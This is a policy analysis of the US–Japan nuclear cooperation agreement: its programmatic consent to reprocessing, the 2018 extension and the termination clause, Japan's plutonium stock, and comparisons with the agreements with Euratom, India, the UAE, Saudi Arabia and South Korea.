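Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than about 93 per cent plutonium-239, but fuel that spends years in a power reactor builds up other isotopes. In Japan's domestic stock at the end of 2025, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 together made up 67 per cent (6,637 of 9,911 kilograms). Gerald Oplinger of Carter's National Security Council staff was therefore technically wrong when he warned of a surplus of "weapons grade" plutonium.

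The main problem is plutonium-240, which emits stray neutrons. These can start the chain reaction before the explosives have fully compressed the core, so that the bomb blows itself apart early. Plutonium-238 produces heat that the design has to remove. Those who play down the risk, as Japanese officials did in 1977, argue that no country would choose material this difficult to use when it could make better.

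American officials have long replied that reactor-grade plutonium would still explode. In 1977 the US government disclosed that it had tested a device made with such plutonium in 1962. Sceptics point out that the government has never published the exact composition, and that "reactor-grade" then covered plutonium purer than most power reactors produce today. It is harder to dismiss the Energy Department's 1997 judgement that even a first-generation design would reliably yield one or a few kilotons. An explosion of a few kilotons would destroy the centre of a city. The department also judged that an advanced nuclear power could make reactor-grade weapons roughly comparable to its other weapons.

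The dispute is mostly about whether Japan's armed forces would want such weapons. They might well prefer purer plutonium for a deterrent that had to be compact and dependable. Japan could produce it by running a reactor for short periods or extract it from the uranium blanket around a breeder reactor's core. The failure of the Monju breeder reactor left Japan with surplus plutonium but also removed one of the better sources of weapon-grade material.

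### What Japan has and what it would still need

A country that has separated plutonium can skip the step in making a nuclear weapon that is slowest and most visible to foreign intelligence services, which is building a reprocessing plant and running highly radioactive fuel through it. Japan has already done this. It would still have to separate the plutonium from the uranium in its MOX powder and turn the plutonium into metal, but it has people who know how to handle the material.

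A working plant at Rokkasho would also add to this by making small losses of plutonium harder to detect. If accountants can measure throughput only to within 1 per cent, as Gary Milhollin told Congress in 1988, the uncertainty on 8 tonnes is 80 kilograms a year. Even with the plant not running, its records and measurements differed by 8.9 kilograms in 2016, slightly more than one significant quantity. The Cabinet Office attributes such gaps to measurement error and to plutonium sticking to equipment, and the IAEA found no sign of diversion in 2016 or 2025.

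Japan would also need several things that reprocessing does not provide:

- a tested or at least credible weapon design, with precisely shaped explosives and a neutron source to start the reaction;
- a warhead that fits a missile or aircraft, although Japan's fighter aircraft and space rockets give it a start on delivery;
- a way to escape inspection, either in secret or by leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice;
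- a government willing to abandon the policy, in place since the 1960s, of not possessing, making or admitting nuclear weapons.

In an assessment sent to Congress with the agreement and reviewed by GAO in 1988, the US government identified much the same gap. Japan had the material and access to much of the technology but lacked some special equipment and production facilities. Japan has had nearly four decades since then to close that gap, but there is no public evidence that it has tried.

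Estimates of the time required vary because they start from different points. Gilinsky and Sokolski think that a country with Japan's technical base could probably arm weapons within weeks of taking its plutonium, but only "if it had secretly done preparatory work". The 1974 American intelligence estimate allowed a few years from a political decision. Both could be right, since most of the difference is the time needed for design and engineering, which the shorter estimate assumes is already done. The longer estimate seems to fit Japan better because inspectors have found no undeclared nuclear work there. However, some weapon design work needs no nuclear material and would be hard for them to find.

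### Did the consent create this ability?

Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, and Sokolski think the consent made the world more dangerous. They argue that Japan's 45 tonnes of plutonium have clearly raised the risk of proliferation, and that American officials would not otherwise have pressed Japan to reduce the stock. The timing partly supports their view, since Japan's holdings quadrupled in the decade after 1993, mostly at British and French plants that the consent covered.

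But Japan had the ability before the consent. The 1974 intelligence estimate predates any plutonium separation at Tokai, and by 1987, after ten years of case-by-case approvals, Japan already had enough material for a device. If the consent had created Japan's latent capability, assessments from before 1988 should look quite different.

A second view is that the consent only removed delay from a programme Japan would have pursued anyway. Local authorities agreed to host the Rokkasho plant in 1985, more than two years before the agreement was signed. Japan had already committed itself to the European plants, and according to Milhollin, Washington had never refused a request to use plutonium. A veto over American material would not have covered all of Japan's plutonium, up to 30 per cent of which was outside American rights in 2014. The delays at Rokkasho since 1997 have come from Japanese engineering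 and safety rules, not from Washington.

This argument is convincing about the weapons option but less so about the size of the plutonium stock. Before 1988, American officials were approving requests from a country with a plausible breeder programme. After the Monju accident in 1995 and the slow start with MOX, the same requests would have been much harder to justify. The Clinton administration disliked civil plutonium but felt bound by existing commitments. Under case-by-case approval, it could have allowed each batch of reprocessing only when a reactor was ready for the plutonium. American officials had attached conditions before, when they held up a plutonium shipment until it had an armed escort. Carter's retreat over Tokai gives reason to doubt that they would have been strict, but a decade of such reviews would probably have kept the stock smaller.

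The most favourable reading is that the consent kept Japan content to remain a non-nuclear ally by ending its resentment at having fewer rights than West Germany. Richard Holbrooke's warning in 1980 of a "fissure" between the United States and Japan gives this some support. Japan has also stayed in the NPT, accepted wider IAEA inspections and not responded to North Korea's nuclear tests with a weapons programme.

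But Japan would probably have done all this anyway. It adopted its non-nuclear policy in the 1960s and ratified the NPT in 1976, before the quarrel over Tokai. In 1974, CIA and State Department analysts named conditions under which Japan might change its mind, and these concerned American security guarantees and new threats, not access to reprocessing. Japanese officials complained about energy and equal treatment, but there is no sign that they linked either to giving up weapons. The National Security Archive's editor found nothing about Japan's nuclear intentions in the American documents he had seen. This reading currently has the least evidence behind it, though Japanese records showing that ministers had made that link would strengthen it considerably.

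How much the loss of routine review still matters will depend on how much plutonium Rokkasho separates. If the plant separates more than four reactors can burn, American officials will have no reprocessing request to refuse. They will have to persuade Japan to slow down, find grounds for an emergency suspension, or end the agreement.

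## What did the automatic extension of 2018 change?

The extension did not change the text of the agreement or Japan's advance consent, but it made the agreement much easier to end. Until July 2018, the United States could end it only if Japan broke certain nuclear commitments or exploded a nuclear device. Since then, either government has been able to end it for any reason on six months' notice. If the agreement ended, Japan's consent to reprocess the American-origin fuel it already holds would probably end too, though the text is ambiguous on this point.

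### An extension that nobody signed

Article 16 of the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* set a term of 30 years from 17 July 1988, after which the agreement continues without a second term or a new expiry date. Either government can end it, at the close of the 30 years or at any later time, by giving six months' written notice.

The two governments signed nothing in 2018, and neither Congress nor Japan's parliament voted on the extension, although many writers called it a renewal. The 1987 text already included the option to end the agreement on six months' notice, which the Associated Press described as a "new condition".

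Congress had therefore accepted a consent with no end date in 1988, even though much of the debate treated it as lasting 30 years. GAO, for example, doubted that anyone could judge timely warning over a 30-year period. Under Article 16, that judgment had to hold until either government gave notice. Gilinsky and Sokolski conclude that the approval was "effectively" permanent.

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's pocketbook explains that a government had to give six months' notice to end the agreement on its anniversary, which made January 2018 the practical deadline. *Renewal of accord with US raises questions over Japan's nuclear plans* (Cai and Pan, 2018) cites Japanese media reports from 17 January that the two governments had decided to let the agreement continue. Legally, they did not need to decide anything, because it would continue unless one of them gave notice. Later that month, Sanyo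 Shimbun's editorial *The Japan-US Nuclear Pact* (2018) noted that neither side had proposed ending or reforming the agreement.

### Why neither government reopened the agreement

A second fixed term would have given Japan more certainty than an agreement that could end on six months' notice. But Japan could get one only by negotiating a change to the text, which would have involved lawmakers in both countries. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center warned in June 2017 that Congress might be harder to persuade than in 1988, because Japan by then had so much plutonium.

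In the United States, a new text would have gone through much the same procedure as in 1987 and 1988. The President would have had to declare in writing that it posed no unreasonable risk to American security, and congressional committees would have held hearings and recommended whether Congress should approve it.

As in 1988, a new agreement could have taken effect without a vote in its favour if it met all the conditions in section 123, although the editorial assumed that Congress would have to approve it. The hearings would still have forced both governments to defend the consent when Japan had about 47 tonnes of plutonium and no breeder programme to use it. If officials had followed GAO's reading of the law, they would also have had to apply the timely-warning test again.

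Japanese supporters of the consent saw that problems at home might make the agreement harder to extend. *The Future of the Japan-US Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, a 2016 conference paper, argued that the two governments should extend it "as it stands now" and urged Japan to deal with problems such as the delays at Rokkasho, the trouble with Monju and the slow progress of the MOX programme.

There is less evidence of American motives. In September 2017, the State Department would neither confirm nor deny a Japanese newspaper report that the governments were preparing an extension, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Automatic Renewal of U.S.-Japan Nuke Agreement Likely, Paper Says* (2017). The Hiroshima editorial suggested that President Trump's departments were too poorly prepared for serious negotiations. Another likely reason not to negotiate is that the United States would gain the right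 to leave the agreement by waiting. Negotiating would have risked a dispute with Japan and might have required concessions.

### American pressure over plutonium

The United States asked Japan to reduce its plutonium stock but did not ask to change the agreement. The State Department and the National Security Council made the request before the extension, according to a Nikkei report of 10 June 2018 summarised by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. A Japanese government source said that Tokyo would respond "in good faith" but that power companies would also have to make an effort, and that this would take time. Any understanding about the stock was unlikely to become part of the agreement.

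Later in June, Foreign Minister Taro Kono called nuclear cooperation with the United States "unstable". Gilinsky and Sokolski found this a remarkable description of a central part of the alliance. On 17 July, Kono told reporters that Japan had to reduce its plutonium to keep the agreement in place and stable. He had a legal as well as a political reason to worry, because either side could now give notice to end the agreement at any time. The Japan Times pointed out that day that this made the agreement's future uncertain.

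Japan responded with two policy documents that month. In its new energy plan, the government noted the American calls and promised to try to cut the stock, NucNet (2018) reported. On 31 July, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission adopted a guideline to cap plutonium production and eventually reduce the stock.

### What the guideline commits Japan to

Montgomery noted that the guideline gave a direction but no timetable or detailed plan. A draft reported by the Asahi Shimbun in June would have allowed Japan to separate only as much plutonium as it expected to use in MOX fuel. This was a significant change in principle, because the Implementing Agreement does not require Japan to show that it needs the plutonium. But the limit would have depended on Japan's forecasts of MOX use, which have been far too high before.

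The guideline is a Japanese policy, not part of the agreement with the United States. If the stock grew, Washington could complain that Japan had broken a public promise, but it could not claim a breach of the agreement on that ground.

So far Japan's plutonium stock has stayed below its earlier level, falling by about 3 tonnes between the end of 2017 and the end of 2025. More than half of that drop came in 2018. The guideline has not been seriously tested, because the Rokkasho reprocessing plant has not yet opened. In 2018 the power companies estimated that 16 to 18 reactors would have to use MOX fuel to keep the stock from rising, but only four use it now.

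The first test should come after the plant opens. Under the official forecast, the stock could rise in the year to March 2029. It would still be below the 2017 level, but it would be hard to call that year's change a reduction. The company plans to run the plant far below capacity for its first two years. The guideline may be one reason, but a new plant would probably start slowly anyway.

### If the United States gave notice

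If the United States gave Japan written notice on 1 January 2027, the agreement would end on 1 July. Article 16 does not require the United States to give a reason.

The United States might have to consult Japan before terminating the agreement. The duty to consult in Article 12 is worded to cover termination generally, so Japan could argue that it applies even without a breach. But the article is about breaches, and its reference to corrective steps makes most sense when one has occurred.

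During the six months, American companies could keep supplying fuel and equipment. After 1 July, new exports of reactors and fuel would stop, because American law allows them only while an agreement is in force. The United States would also no longer be bound by its promise in the 1987 minutes to take the necessary and feasible steps to ensure a reliable supply of nuclear fuel, including timely enrichment.

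This could hurt Japanese power companies, though it is hard to say how much. Japan Press Weekly's *Japan-US civil nuclear agreement looks set for extension* (2017), citing the Communist Party newspaper Akahata, put the American share of Japan's enriched uranium fuel imports at 73 per cent. That figure may instead be the share of Japan's existing enriched uranium that is subject to American rights, which was also just over 70 per cent in 2014. Either way, the companies could use fuel they already had while they looked for other suppliers.

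The controls on American material already in Japan would mostly remain. Article 16(3) lists the provisions that continue after termination "to the extent applicable".

| Subject | Position after termination |
|---|---|
| New American fuel and reactors | Supply stops |
| Reprocessing, plutonium storage, exports and enrichment to 20 per cent or more | Japan still needs US agreement (Articles 3 to 6) |
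| Physical protection, peaceful use and safeguards | Obligations continue (Articles 7 to 9) |
| Long-term arrangements for reprocessing, storage and transfers | Duty to make and perform them continues (Article 11) |
| Return of material to the United States | Right continues, but only after a breach or a nuclear explosion (Article 12) |
| The programmatic consent itself | Probably ends, but open to dispute |

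Ending the agreement would not by itself allow the United States to demand Japan's plutonium back. The United States could do so if Japan later reprocessed American-origin fuel without the necessary consent, because that would break Article 5.

Article 13, which applied the 1988 rules to fuel supplied under the 1968 agreement, is not on the list of surviving provisions. The governments could therefore also disagree about which controls still covered that older fuel.

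### Would the programmatic consent survive?

Article 3(1) of the Implementing Agreement keeps it in force "under Article 11" of the main agreement for as long as the main agreement lasts. On the most natural reading, the consent would end with the main agreement on 1 July, and Japan would again have to ask for each approval.

Japan could point out that Article 11 survives termination, and argue that the duty to "perform" long-term arrangements in good faith would mean little if the only arrangement made under that article ended.

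Japan has a more practical argument based on storage. The rule that both governments must agree on storage sites also survives, but their general agreement on those sites is in the Implementing Agreement. If the Implementing Agreement lapsed, Japan might be holding tonnes of American-origin plutonium without valid permission, even though it had not moved any of it. The negotiators probably did not want that result. But the governments could avoid it with a separate storage agreement, so it does not prove that the consent to reprocess would survive.

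The United States could answer that a duty to make arrangements does not require keeping one particular arrangement forever. The negotiators included a clause that ends the Implementing Agreement when the main agreement ends, and this clause would have little purpose if the consent continued afterward.

The American reading seems stronger. The consent would probably end, but the United States would still have to negotiate in good faith on a replacement. Japan could not force the question into arbitration.

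If the American reading is right, termination would give the United States a great deal of control, because Japan would need separate approval to reprocess American-origin fuel at Rokkasho and would lose its standing approval to bring plutonium back from Britain and France. If Japan's reading is right, the United States would lose exports and gain almost no control over reprocessing.

### How much leverage does the clause give Washington?

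Gilinsky and Sokolski used the anniversary to argue that Japan should end reprocessing, starting with a freeze on Rokkasho. In their view, no inspection system can give timely warning once a country has separated plutonium, because the material could go into a weapon within days. They also argued that Japan would save a great deal of money by giving up the plant, which was designed for a breeder-reactor future that never arrived. They wanted the United States to say clearly that it opposed the plant and to rule out reprocessing in future nuclear agreements. They did not ask Washington to end its agreement with Japan, and they accepted that Japan would decide what to do about Rokkasho.

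The right to terminate could strengthen an American demand to discuss limits on Japan's plutonium. Before July 2018, Japan could refuse and rely on a consent that the United States could suspend only in extreme circumstances. Now a refusal carries some risk that the United States will end the whole agreement. The Associated Press concluded that Japan's programme had become more susceptible to American policy, and Kono's remarks suggest that he agreed.

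The events of 2018 are only weak evidence of this. Japan promised to reduce its stock just as the new right took effect, but it already had other reasons to do so, including criticism from abroad and the failure of Monju. It also gave up very little, since it accepted no deadline and kept Rokkasho. If Japan had believed Washington might end the agreement, it would probably have offered more.

It had good reason to doubt this. Ending the agreement would damage relations with a country that hosts about 50,000 American troops, and American nuclear suppliers would lose business. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Japan-U.S. Relations* (2018), Japan was already worried about Trump's scepticism towards alliances, and many experts thought it might seek other partners if the United States drew back. Termination could also make Japan more interested in nuclear weapons if Japan took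 it as a sign that American protection was weakening.

A threat can still be credible when carrying it out would hurt the country making it. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on some Japanese steel and aluminium and considered tariffs on cars. Japan then accepted bilateral trade talks it had been reluctant to enter, probably to avoid the car tariffs. But a president can raise or lower a tariff in small steps, whereas giving notice puts the whole nuclear agreement at risk. Trump was also unlikely to take that risk over plutonium, since he had said as a candidate that Japan might be better off with its own nuclear weapons. If he had used the threat to win trade concessions, Japan could have cited the 1987 minutes, which forbid using the agreement for commercial advantage.

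The clause is therefore more useful for starting a negotiation than for forcing Japan to close Rokkasho. Under Article 16(4), the United States can require Japan to consult about whether to amend or replace the agreement. It could ask for a ceiling on separated plutonium, or a rule that Rokkasho may process fuel only when a reactor is ready to use the plutonium. Japan could refuse, but it would have to consider what Washington might do next.

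As far as the public record shows, neither government has given notice or tried to revise the clause. Three weeks after the extension, senior officials met in Tokyo for a regular meeting on civil nuclear cooperation. In their joint statement of 8 August 2018, they reaffirmed their commitment to keep nuclear material from terrorists and described plans to strengthen cooperation. In 2019 the Department of Energy was still handling Japanese requests under the agreement.

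## Which other countries have been given advance consent?

Several US partners besides Japan have had some form of advance consent. Sweden, Norway and Finland had a narrow version before Japan did, the European Community got a broader one in 1996, and India has one that depends on new plants. But Japan appears to be the only country without nuclear weapons that has used advance consent to reprocess fuel at home.

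The table compares these terms with those of two agreements in the Middle East. One rules out reprocessing and enrichment, and the other may lead to enrichment.

| Partner | What Washington approved in advance | Where | What still needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Norway, Finland (1984–85) | Reprocessing of their spent fuel | Named plants in Britain and France | Bringing the plutonium home |
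| Japan (1988) | Reprocessing, plutonium fuel and storage, return of plutonium from Europe | Listed plants in Japan, Britain and France | New plants abroad; most plutonium exports |
| Euratom (1996) | Reprocessing, plutonium fuel and storage | Listed plants inside the Community | Sending plutonium to most outside countries |
| India (2008) | Reprocessing | New national plants under IAEA safeguards | Any plant beyond the two in a 2010 arrangement |
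| United Arab Emirates (2009) | Nothing; it renounced reprocessing and enrichment | None | Not applicable |
| Saudi Arabia (signed 2026) | A two-year joint study of enrichment | Possibly an American-run plant in the kingdom | Building the plant |

### Sweden, Norway and Finland

The Reagan administration first gave long-term advance consent in its agreements with the three Nordic countries, as GAO recounted in its 1988 opinion. For 30 years, these countries could send American-origin spent fuel to designated plants in Britain and France without asking each time. The consent was in the minutes to each agreement, which were an integral part of the agreement.

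A Swedish power company could therefore have its fuel reprocessed at La Hague. It needed a separate American approval under section 131 to bring the plutonium back to Sweden, and Congress would hear of the request. The plutonium stayed in France, which already had nuclear weapons, until the United States approved its return.

Congress as a body did not challenge the Nordic agreements, but Senator Alan Cranston, Representatives Howard Wolpe and Michael Barnes, and six public interest organisations sued. They disputed the administration's authority to approve reprocessing or transfers in advance. In *Cranston v. Reagan* (1985), a federal district court dismissed the case as non-justiciable, meaning that it was not a question for courts to decide.

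The dismissal left open whether advance consent was legal, but in practice it favoured the administration. Opponents of the Japanese agreement three years later had little reason to expect help from a court and had to win in Congress.

### Europe got better terms than Japan

The Japanese deal did not win over the members of Euratom, who held out until 1995 and got better terms. The *Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* allows them to reprocess American-origin fuel, and to make plutonium fuel from it, at any plant on an attached list. It also replaced the agreements with Sweden and Finland, which had joined the Community by then, but not the one with Norway, which had not joined.

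All the reprocessing plants on the original list were in France and Britain, but the plutonium fuel plants were more widely spread. Belgium had two, at Dessel, and Germany had the one with the largest listed capacity, at Hanau (160 tonnes a year, compared with 128 at Sellafield). Countries without nuclear weapons could therefore handle separated plutonium on an industrial scale without asking the United States. They could also use it as reactor fuel, store it at listed sites and enrich American uranium up to 20 per cent. Neither side may use the agreement to impede the movement of nuclear material within the Community, so Sweden and Finland apparently escaped the restriction on bringing plutonium home.

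The agreement does not confine reprocessing to France and Britain. Euratom can add a plant anywhere in its territory by sending a notice, and the United States has 30 days to acknowledge it. As with Japan, the acknowledgement can only confirm receipt. If Germany had decided to build a reprocessing plant, Euratom would have had to confirm that:

- its own safeguards rules applied in full;
- it had agreed inspection arrangements with the IAEA, where the plant was subject to IAEA inspection;
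- it would protect the plant adequately.

It would not have needed to agree a safeguards concept with Washington first, whereas Japan must do so for a new type of plant. On this point, the non-nuclear members of Euratom have more freedom on paper than Japan.

The United States would also find it harder to suspend Europe's consent. To do so, it needs objective evidence of a serious security threat or a significantly greater risk of proliferation, arising from something as grave as a nuclear explosion by a non-nuclear member or a material violation of the NPT. Only the President can decide to suspend consent, after cabinet-level consultation. The agreement expressly excludes disagreement over fuel-cycle choices as a reason for suspension.

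Any suspension of consent must cover all the listed reprocessing and plutonium fuel work in the Community "taken as a whole". With Japan, the United States can suspend consent for one plant and leave the others running. In Europe, a problem at a Belgian fuel plant would force the United States to choose between doing nothing and suspending consent for the French industry as well, which makes suspension less likely.

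### Did the European agreement roll over in April 2026?

The US–Euratom agreement very probably continued past April 2026. It took effect on 12 April 1996 for 30 years and then continues for five years at a time unless one side gives six months' notice. To end it when the first term expired, one side would have had to give notice by about 12 October 2025. Kerr and Nikitin still listed Euratom among the partners with active agreements in September 2026.

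That listing is good evidence but not quite proof. If one side gives notice, the two must try to agree on which rights survive, including the right to reprocess. If they cannot agree, an arbitration tribunal decides, and the agreement stays in force in the meantime. The agreement could therefore have been active in September even if one side had given notice, although such a serious dispute would be hard to keep secret.

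If neither side gave notice, neither can simply leave before April 2031. Japan's arrangement is less secure, because the United States can now give notice at any time and Japan cannot force a dispute about surviving rights into arbitration.

The European rollover also matters to Japan because it extends consents for sending plutonium from Europe to Japan, which still keeps part of its stock in France. These consents are in notes that American and European officials exchanged about the US–Japan agreement the day after it took effect in July 1988. The 1995 agreement keeps the notes in effect for as long as it remains in force and confirms that they cover plutonium in MOX fuel.

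### India had to build a new plant

India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, so it could not meet the usual American conditions. Congress passed a law in 2006 exempting cooperation with India from some of these conditions and another in 2008 approving a nuclear cooperation agreement. The agreement gives India consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, but only in a new national plant that India must build and operate under IAEA safeguards. This keeps the fuel out of India's older plants, some of which have served the weapons programme.

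The two governments still had to settle the procedures, which they did on 30 July 2010 in a subsequent arrangement covering two new plants. It lets American officials inspect the physical protection measures there and receive information about them. Congress had 30 days of continuous session to block the arrangement and did not. If India wants to reprocess American-origin fuel at a third plant, the US government has to submit a new arrangement to Congress.

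This is close to what Gary Milhollin wanted for new Japanese plants in 1988. India got a standing permission for whole plants, so American officials do not review each batch of fuel, but they and Congress do review any extension of the permission to more plants. Japan needed no such review to add Rokkasho. India, which is outside the NPT, thus got advance consent but accepted closer American oversight of its new plants than Japan had.

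### The Emirates gave up the option

The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or possess plants for either purpose. The promise covers everything on its territory, including fuel from other suppliers. If the country breaks the promise, the United States may end cooperation and demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied. The Emirates also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, before American companies could get export licences.

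American officials presented these terms as a model for the region, and a State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard" in 2010. In December 2013, however, the Obama administration announced that it would not require every partner to renounce enrichment and reprocessing. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains only a political statement in its preamble that the country intends to buy its fuel on the international market.

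The Emirates did protect itself against a neighbour getting a better deal. Under an agreed minute quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2020), its terms will be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of other countries in the Middle East. The Saudi agreement gives the Emirates a good reason to invoke that minute.

### What Saudi Arabia would get

The United States and Saudi Arabia announced their agreement on 22 July 2026. A week later, Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the two governments would spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia made commercial sense. If they decided it did, an American company would build and run the plant. If not, Saudi Arabia could not pursue enrichment for ten years, alone or with another foreign partner.

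Saudi Arabia's terms are weaker than advance consent. Japan could reprocess at Tokai as soon as its agreement took effect, whereas Saudi Arabia gets a study and would not control the plant that might follow. A further study could still lead to enrichment up to 20 per cent, according to The Pulse of NH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

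The inspection terms are also unusual. Saudi Arabia has a standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA but does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. Instead, inspectors would get extra access, at 24 hours' notice or less, only at sites where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal, argues that this would do little to uncover secret work elsewhere in the country. That criticism seems right, since the main purpose of the Additional Protocol was to find such work.

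The administration has kept two side letters classified, so nobody outside the two governments and Congress can yet judge the enrichment terms fully. The Arms Control Association thinks the letters probably contain more detail on enrichment. President Trump has added to the confusion by insisting that Saudi Arabia will not enrich uranium at all.

### Where the Saudi agreement stands in Congress

Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August, but the 90-day review began only on 14 September and runs until 13 December, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September, and Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced one in October.

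At the start of December, the senators expected a vote on the 3rd or the 8th. The vote can hardly stop the Saudi agreement. Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reported Merkley as saying that the House, which would also have to pass the resolution, could not act in time. Congress has never passed a resolution disapproving a civil nuclear agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*.

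Once the review ends, the two governments must still exchange letters to bring the agreement into force. Trump has suggested that he may wait until Saudi Arabia normalises relations with Israel, although the agreement does not mention this condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis by an institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to take effect later in December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and could make the agreement harder to carry out once they take control in January.

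The dispute most like the Japanese one concerns what happens after the two-year study. Markey and Merkley want the administration to promise in writing that it will not transfer enrichment technology without a second review and vote in Congress, but it has not done so. Without that promise, Congress's only clear chance to object might come before anyone knows whether there will be a plant, much as it did with the planned Japanese plants in 1988.

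### Were there really no exceptions for 50 years?

The United States gave Japan and Euratom advance consent to reprocess, and Congress made an exception for India by statute. Thomas Countryman, who led the American side in the last round of nuclear negotiations with South Korea, was therefore wrong, taken literally, when he told Korea JoongAng Daily that for 50 years "there have not been any exceptions made in 123 agreements" until the Saudi one.

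Countryman may have meant exceptions to the gold standard, since that was the subject of the article. But that standard dates from 2009, and the Obama administration declined to make it a universal requirement in 2013. The demand for an Additional Protocol is also less than 50 years old. The IAEA completed the model protocol in 1997, and the United States concluded agreements with Argentina and Brazil soon afterwards without requiring it.

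A narrower version of Countryman's claim is easier to defend. Japan, the Europeans and India had reprocessing plants before Washington gave them consent. Saudi Arabia has no working power reactor and cannot enrich uranium, so the United States would be helping to create a capability there, which none of the earlier agreements in the table did. Even the generous Japanese agreement excluded American help with reprocessing technology. The Saudi agreement is a departure on this reading, but his "any exceptions" is a much broader claim.

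### What predicts consent?

Any explanation of why some partners received advance consent is tentative, because there are only a handful of cases and the likely causes overlap. Existing reprocessing plants seem to be the best guide. Every partner that won consent to reprocess at home was already doing so, while the Nordic countries won consent only for the British and French plants they wanted to use. The Emirates had no reprocessing plants and gave up the option to reprocess.

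This pattern has a plausible explanation. When a country already has a reprocessing plant, an American refusal angers its government and threatens its investment but does not remove its ability to separate plutonium. Refusing a country without a plant causes less conflict and does more to limit the spread of that ability. The pattern also creates a bad incentive, because a country that wants consent has reason to build first and negotiate later.

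Bargaining power affected how good the terms were. Japan could wait because its old agreement ran until 2003. Euratom waited longer and got firmer protection against suspension and termination. Saudi Arabia has no plants, but it can offer American companies a large reactor market or turn to China or Russia. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the deal partly on those grounds. If the study leads to an enrichment plant, Saudi Arabia will have gained through bargaining power what previously seemed to require an existing industry.

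Being a US ally does little to explain which countries got advance consent. In the 1980s Norway belonged to NATO while Sweden and Finland were neutral, yet all three got essentially the same consent. India also got consent without being an ally. South Korea is an ally but still has to ask for US approval. An alliance may make officials more willing to trust a partner, as it did with Japan, but it has not guaranteed consent.

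Region mattered in 2009, when Washington wanted strict terms for the whole Middle East, but it does not explain why Saudi Arabia later got looser ones. Timing explains a little more. Reagan's change of policy made the Nordic and Japanese consents possible, and competition with China and Russia helped the Saudis. But Clinton, though unenthusiastic about civil plutonium, concluded the generous agreement with Euratom at a time when Europe's reprocessing plants were already running.

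## Why does South Korea not have the same consent, and could it get it?

South Korea had no reprocessing plant when the United States began giving advance consent in the 1980s, and it had tried to buy one in the 1970s while its president was exploring nuclear weapons. Its current 2015 agreement with the United States describes how it might get advance consent but does not give it. In November 2025 the Trump administration promised to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing. The two governments met to discuss this in June 2026 but had made no further progress by early December. South Korea could still get a narrow permission, but probably not one like Japan's.

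### How the two allies' terms differ

| Subject | Japan (1988) | South Korea (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing at home | Approved in advance at listed plants | Needs US agreement, except for the first stage of pyroprocessing, as research |
| Enrichment below 20 per cent | Allowed without asking | Needs a written agreement reached through a joint commission |
| Enrichment above 20 per cent | Needs US agreement | Not allowed for US-origin uranium |
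| Storage of separated plutonium | Approved in advance at listed sites | Needs US agreement |
| Reprocessing in Europe | Approved, and the plutonium may come home | Possible, but bringing the plutonium home as MOX fuel needs US agreement |
| Limit on the stock | None | Pyroprocessing must not build up more material than South Korea reasonably needs |
| Duration | 30 years, then until either side gives six months' notice | 20 years, then one extension of five years |

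South Korea has some advance consent. According to the Arms Control Association's *S. Korea, U.S. Sign Civil Nuclear Pact* (2015), its agreement with the United States gives advance consent for "relatively noncontroversial activities" but not for enrichment or pyroprocessing. The terms for reprocessing in Europe, which Kim and Hibbs described shortly before the two governments signed, resemble those the Nordic countries got in the 1980s.

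South Korea's rights differ from Japan's as much on enrichment as on reprocessing, although comparisons usually focus on plutonium. Unlike South Korea, Japan can enrich American uranium for ordinary reactor fuel without asking the United States for permission.

The South Korean agreement took effect on 25 November 2015, so its first term ends in November 2035. It then continues to 2040 unless one side gives notice at least two years before the first term ends (Obama, 2015, *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*). The governments must begin consulting about a further extension soon after November 2032. A congressional analyst told the Arms Control Association that the short term was South Korea's idea, because it would let Seoul return to the disputed points fairly soon.

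Neither agreement bans enrichment or reprocessing outright. The South Korean agreement restricts what Seoul may do with material and technology supplied by the United States, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*. In principle, South Korea could enrich uranium from another supplier in a plant with no American technology. It would have much more trouble finding fuel it could reprocess without American consent, because American consent rights generally extend to foreign uranium used in American-supplied reactors, and South Korea built its nuclear industry with American help.

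### Why Washington treated them differently

In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee feared that American troops would leave the peninsula while the threat from North Korea grew. *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026) recounts that he explored an independent weapons programme. His government sought sensitive technology abroad, and in 1975 it contracted with a French company for a small reprocessing plant. The Ford administration used South Korea's dependence on American nuclear cooperation to press it to cancel the contract, and Seoul gave up the purchase in early 1976.

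Orta attributes both the 1974 nuclear agreement and South Korea's entry into the NPT in 1975 to this American pressure. The dates make this doubtful for the agreement, which the two governments signed in 1972 and amended in 1974, before the French contract. Like Japan's 1968 agreement, it required a joint determination about safeguards before anyone could reprocess American fuel.

Japan's plant at Tokai was nearly finished when the Ford administration challenged it later in 1976, whereas South Korea had only a contract, which was much easier to stop. The 1978 Act then put South Korea at a further disadvantage, because the Act's weaker timely-warning test for existing plants could not apply to anything South Korea built later.

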